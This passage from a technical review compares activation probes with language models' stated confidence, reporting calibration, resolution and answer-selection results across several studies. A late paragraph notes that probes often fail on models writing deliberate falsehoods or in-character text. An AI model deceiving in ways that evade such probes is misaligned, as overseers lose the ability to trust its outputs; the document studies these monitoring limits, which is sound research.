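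| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 42% | 78% | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | MATH | 42% | 74% | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-7B | AIME | 42% | 31% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

For Qwen-1.5B, the ECE closely follows the difference in base rates. The AUROC is almost the same on GSM8K and AIME, but the ECE is seven times as high on GSM8K, where the share of correct answers is furthest from that in the training data. The pattern does not hold for Qwen-7B, whose probe had an ECE of only 0.07 on GSM8K. The probe's average output there must therefore have been at least 0.71, far above the 42% share of correct answers in its training data. The probe could evidently detect from the model's activations that the school problems were easier than the puzzles.

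Llama-8B's mathematics probes gave lower scores on harder problems, but the scores were still too high. The probes trained on GSM8K and MATH had average outputs of around 0.7 on their own test sets. On AIME, their ECEs were 0.25 and 0.28, and their average outputs cannot have been above about 0.40.

Ranking can also get worse when a probe is tested on a dataset it was not trained on. For QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.55 on GSM8K, barely above chance, with an ECE of 0.22. The transfer tables for models other than Llama-8B mistakenly repeat Llama-8B's values in the cells where training and test data match, so the changes printed beside the transfer results are measured from the wrong baseline. The transfer AUROCs and ECEs themselves differ from model to model and seem unaffected.

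### Before the answer appears

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how early a probe can predict the next intermediate answer. They ran Llama-8B on MATH and read its activations after each paragraph leading up to that answer.

The probe classified 79% of the answers correctly at the end of the piece. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower at 95%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

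The ECE was highest at the first paragraph and fell to its minimum, 0.03, about 60% of the way through, while the Brier score kept improving until the end. After the 60% mark, the probe's probabilities did not become better calibrated on average, but they moved further from the base rate in the correct direction. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, this later gain was in resolution. An evaluator who chose the reading position by ECE alone would stop at 60% and lose much of the information the answer adds.

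### Stopping at the first confident answer

A reasoning model often keeps checking after it has found the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the model at the first intermediate answer whose probability passed a threshold. On MATH, Llama-8B got 88.6% of the problems right when it reasoned to the end. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% with about 24% fewer. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5%, while the probe with a threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4% for the same number of tokens.

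The saving is evidence of good ranking more than of good calibration. Squaring all the probe's probabilities would change its calibration a great deal, but a threshold of 0.81 would then stop at exactly the same answers as 0.9 did before. The curve of accuracy against the amount saved would be identical. Calibration helps only in choosing the threshold before seeing the results.

A probe can have a low ECE over all intermediate answers and still be overconfident about the ones at which the stopping rule stops, so an evaluator should also check calibration on those answers alone. The rule takes the first answer to pass, which gives the probe several chances to be wrong about one problem. If all seven intermediate answers to a problem are wrong, and each has an independent 10% chance of scoring above 0.9, the rule stops at a wrong answer 52% of the time.

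### A probe against stated confidence

Xi and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They asked two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, 1,000 questions from each of four sets and sampled ten answers to each question. They also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. Their probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its input is the activation just before the answer.

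They trained it on about 10,000 answers to TriviaQA training questions and used only TriviaQA validation data to choose the layer and the penalty. EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA therefore test transfer to new factual questions. The ECE uses ten equal-width bins. For Qwen3-14B:

| Test set | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Reliability, stated | Reliability, probe | Resolution, stated | Resolution, probe |
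|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.116 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.297 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.207 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.480 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The probe is better than the model's stated confidence in every row. On TriviaQA, its Brier score is 0.103 lower, and the decomposition attributes about half of that to better calibration and half to better resolution. On EntityQuestions, the difference is 0.358, mostly from calibration, because the model kept stating high confidence on questions that it mostly got wrong. On SimpleQA, neither the probe nor the stated confidence has much resolution, and the probe's lead comes almost entirely from being less overconfident.

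On NQ-open, for example, the model gave a readable confidence for only 72% of its answers, while the probe could score all of them. Xi and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions for which every method had at least five valid scores. Averaged over the four sets, the ECE was 0.449 for stated confidence and 0.049 for the probe, so missing scores do not explain the gap.

### When stated confidence gets the same labels

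Unlike the model's stated confidence, the probe was trained on thousands of graded answers. For a fairer comparison, Xi and colleagues also fitted isotonic regression to the stated confidence on TriviaQA and applied the result unchanged to the other datasets. The probe's values differ slightly from those above because they come from a second evaluation.

| Test set | ECE, stated and recalibrated | ECE, probe | Brier, stated and recalibrated | Brier, probe |
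|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.128 | 0.080 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.022 | 0.229 | 0.109 |
| NQ-open | 0.245 | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.181 |
| SimpleQA | 0.310 | 0.089 | 0.203 | 0.089 |

On TriviaQA, calibrating the stated confidence on labeled answers from the right population eliminates the probe's twelvefold advantage in ECE. The probe still has a lower Brier score because it better separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

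On the other three sets, the probe's ECE is between a third and a twelfth of the recalibrated value. This is stronger evidence for the probe than the raw comparison. Both methods were trained on TriviaQA answers, nearly three quarters of them correct, and were then tested on much harder questions. The activations reflected the change in difficulty, while the stated confidence mostly did not.

A user who sees only the model's text can benefit indirectly from a probe. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in the model's sampled answers with the probe's scores, then trained the base version of the same model on the edited answers. On the three transfer sets, the new model's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model and 0.062 for the probe.

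### How stable the low values are

The ECE of 0.014 on EntityQuestions is partly luck. Xi and colleagues looked at the 40 probe configurations whose Brier scores on the validation data were within 0.005 of the best. The TriviaQA data contained no clear reason to prefer one over another. The worst ECE among them was 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. These are still far below the values for stated confidence, but the probes differ much more on new questions than one would expect from the validation data.

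Measured ECE also depends on the size of the test set. The probe's ECE was 0.015 on all 10,000 TriviaQA answers, but it ranged from 0.028 to 0.053 in ten random samples of 500 answers, which is about the increase that chance alone would produce.

The probe's advantage over stated confidence is also smaller outside short factual questions. Xi and colleagues trained a new probe for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and its ECE was 0.030, compared with 0.085 for stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question, the values were 0.089 and 0.127.

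On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the order reversed, and the stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe. The TriviaQA probe, applied without retraining, had an AUROC of 0.864, well above the 0.638 of the stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.045 for the stated confidence. The stated confidence had a low ECE because the model was nearly always confident and 94% of the scored answers were correct.

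Xi and colleagues attribute the probe's error to the difference in accuracy between the two sets, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the probe's average output had stayed at the training share of 0.735, it would have been too low by 0.21, not 0.40. Only 5.6% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.056 to the ECE, which puts the average output between 0.55 and 0.66. The probe's scores fell even though the model was more accurate on the math problems than on the trivia questions, so something else about mathematical text must have shifted the activations along the probe's direction. Correcting only for the new base rate would have left much of this error.

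### Choosing among answers to one question

Xi and colleagues tested whether a probe with an AUROC of 0.948 was good at picking the best of several answers. They sampled 32 answers to each question and took the one with the highest probe score. They compared the results with a majority vote and with the share of questions for which at least one of the 32 answers was right, which is the upper limit for any selector.

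| Test set | AUROC, all answers | AUROC within a question | Highest probe score | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

The probe did about as well as a majority vote and fell far short of the best possible result. The within-question AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question, explains why. Over all four sets, it was 0.650 for the probe and 0.637 for the frequency of the answer among the samples. For Ministral-3-8B, the frequency did slightly better than the probe.

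This can happen even when a probe is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the model gets 90% of its answers right on half of the questions and 10% right on the other half, and a probe outputs 0.9 for every answer in the first half and 0.1 for every answer in the second. The probe's ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.90. But all the answers to any one question have the same score, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the probe is useless for choosing between them.

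The real probe is somewhat better than this, but it mostly detects whether the model tends to answer correctly about the subject of the question. Bao and colleagues' filter probably worked similarly, since it also pooled many answers to each question. Such a signal still helps someone decide whether to trust the model or look the answer up, though it is less useful for getting a better answer from the same model.

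### Calibration within groups

In the example, the probe is calibrated for each kind of question separately. A real probe may not be, because errors in different groups can cancel, as they can between data sets in a pooled ECE. Calibration within groups is the stricter condition

E[Y | P = p, G = g] = p

for every score p and every group g.

Xi and colleagues report figures that show the difference. They sorted the 1,000 TriviaQA questions by how far the probe's average score was from the frequency of the model's answers. A positive value in the last column means the probe was overconfident.

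| Probe score compared with answer frequency | Questions | Share correct | Probe score minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 23 | 0.635 | −0.165 |
| Lower | 86 | 0.700 | −0.123 |
| About equal | 579 | 0.739 | −0.003 |
| Higher | 178 | 0.610 | +0.052 |
| Much higher | 134 | 0.766 | +0.078 |

The errors nearly cancel when weighted by the number of questions, averaging +0.004. The weighted average of their absolute values is 0.036, more than twice the probe's overall ECE. A user can form these groups without labels by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. When the model gives the same answer much more often than expected from the probe's score, the score is probably too low. Combining the score with the rate of agreement should therefore give better probabilities than the probe alone.

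The errors are larger still for single questions. Xi and colleagues took 20 sampled answers to each training question, averaged the probe's scores over half of them, and compared the result with the share of correct answers in the other half. After they removed the sampling noise in that share, the root-mean-square error was 0.187 with ten scores averaged and 0.229 with a single score. Averaging helps so little because most of the error is the same for every answer to a given question. A probe can therefore have an ECE near 0.015 and still typically be off by nearly 0.2 in estimating how often the model answers a particular question correctly.

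Another group that can be identified without labels is multiple-choice questions on which the model's usual answer changes with the order of the options. Xi and colleagues asked each MMLU test question with its options in four orders. In this group, 42% of the model's answers were correct, but the probe's average score was 0.57. The ECE across all the test questions was 0.030.

They also report that the probe averaged 0.67 on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in every order. Because this group includes only wrong answers, even a perfectly calibrated probe would look overconfident on it, since some of the items it rightly scores at 0.9 are false. The result does show that the probe cannot be relied on to detect errors that the model makes consistently, because the model's activations in those cases are much like its activations when it is right.

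All three studies measured calibration on ordinary statements, questions and summaries, not on text that a model writes under instructions to deceive or while playing a character. Experiments by von Klinski and colleagues and by Cooney showed that probes often fail on models that have a reason to write falsehoods. A low ECE on honest answers doesn't show that a probe is calibrated on deceptive or in-character text, because the share of false statements and the activations that go with them may both be different. An evaluator who expects to use a probe on such text needs labeled examples of it and should report their ECE separately, so that the more numerous ordinary items don't hide the errors.

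### Which results can be compared

The three studies differ in almost every choice that affects the scores:

| Study | Bins for ECE | Test items per set | Share true or correct | Recalibration of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 10, equal-mass | 998 (XSum), 2,000 (SciQ), 5,700 (MMLU) | 50%, or 55% for TriviaQA | Platt scaling for the support vector machine only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | 104 to 11,730 | 21% to 84% in the training data | None described; weighted loss in training |
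| Xi and colleagues | 10, equal-width | 10,000 answers to 1,000 questions | 7% to 73% for Qwen3-14B | None |

Comparisons within a study are the safest, provided that the items and labels stay the same. Bao and colleagues' four probes meet this condition on each test set, although one of them benefited from Platt scaling. Zhang and colleagues' transfer results also meet it for one model and one test set, where only the training data change. Xi and colleagues' comparison of a probe with stated confidence nearly meets it, and their check on common questions accounts for the remaining difference.

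Comparing models within the table from Zhang and colleagues is harder. Each model produced its own answers, so the probes were tested on different items with different base rates. On GSM8K, the Brier score was 0.07 for Llama-70B and 0.17 for Llama-8B, a gap that may partly reflect the larger model's higher share of correct answers. Skill scores would remove some of the effect of base rates, but not the effect of different items.

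ECEs from different studies may not be comparable even when the test sets have the same name. Bao and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both used MMLU, but the probe in one study judged a supplied option that was right half the time, while the probe in the other judged the model's own choice, which was right 84% of the time. Both also used sampled answers to TriviaQA, of which 55% were correct in one study and 73% in the other. The studies also used different models and bins.

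AUROC avoids the problems of binning and scale, but it also depends on the mix of questions. If a set combines very easy and very hard questions, a probe can reach a high AUROC by recognizing difficulty alone. The 0.948 on TriviaQA and the 0.84 that Zhang and colleagues found for Llama-8B on MATH therefore do not show which probe reads its model better. Comparing the probes would require running both on the same model's answers to the same questions.
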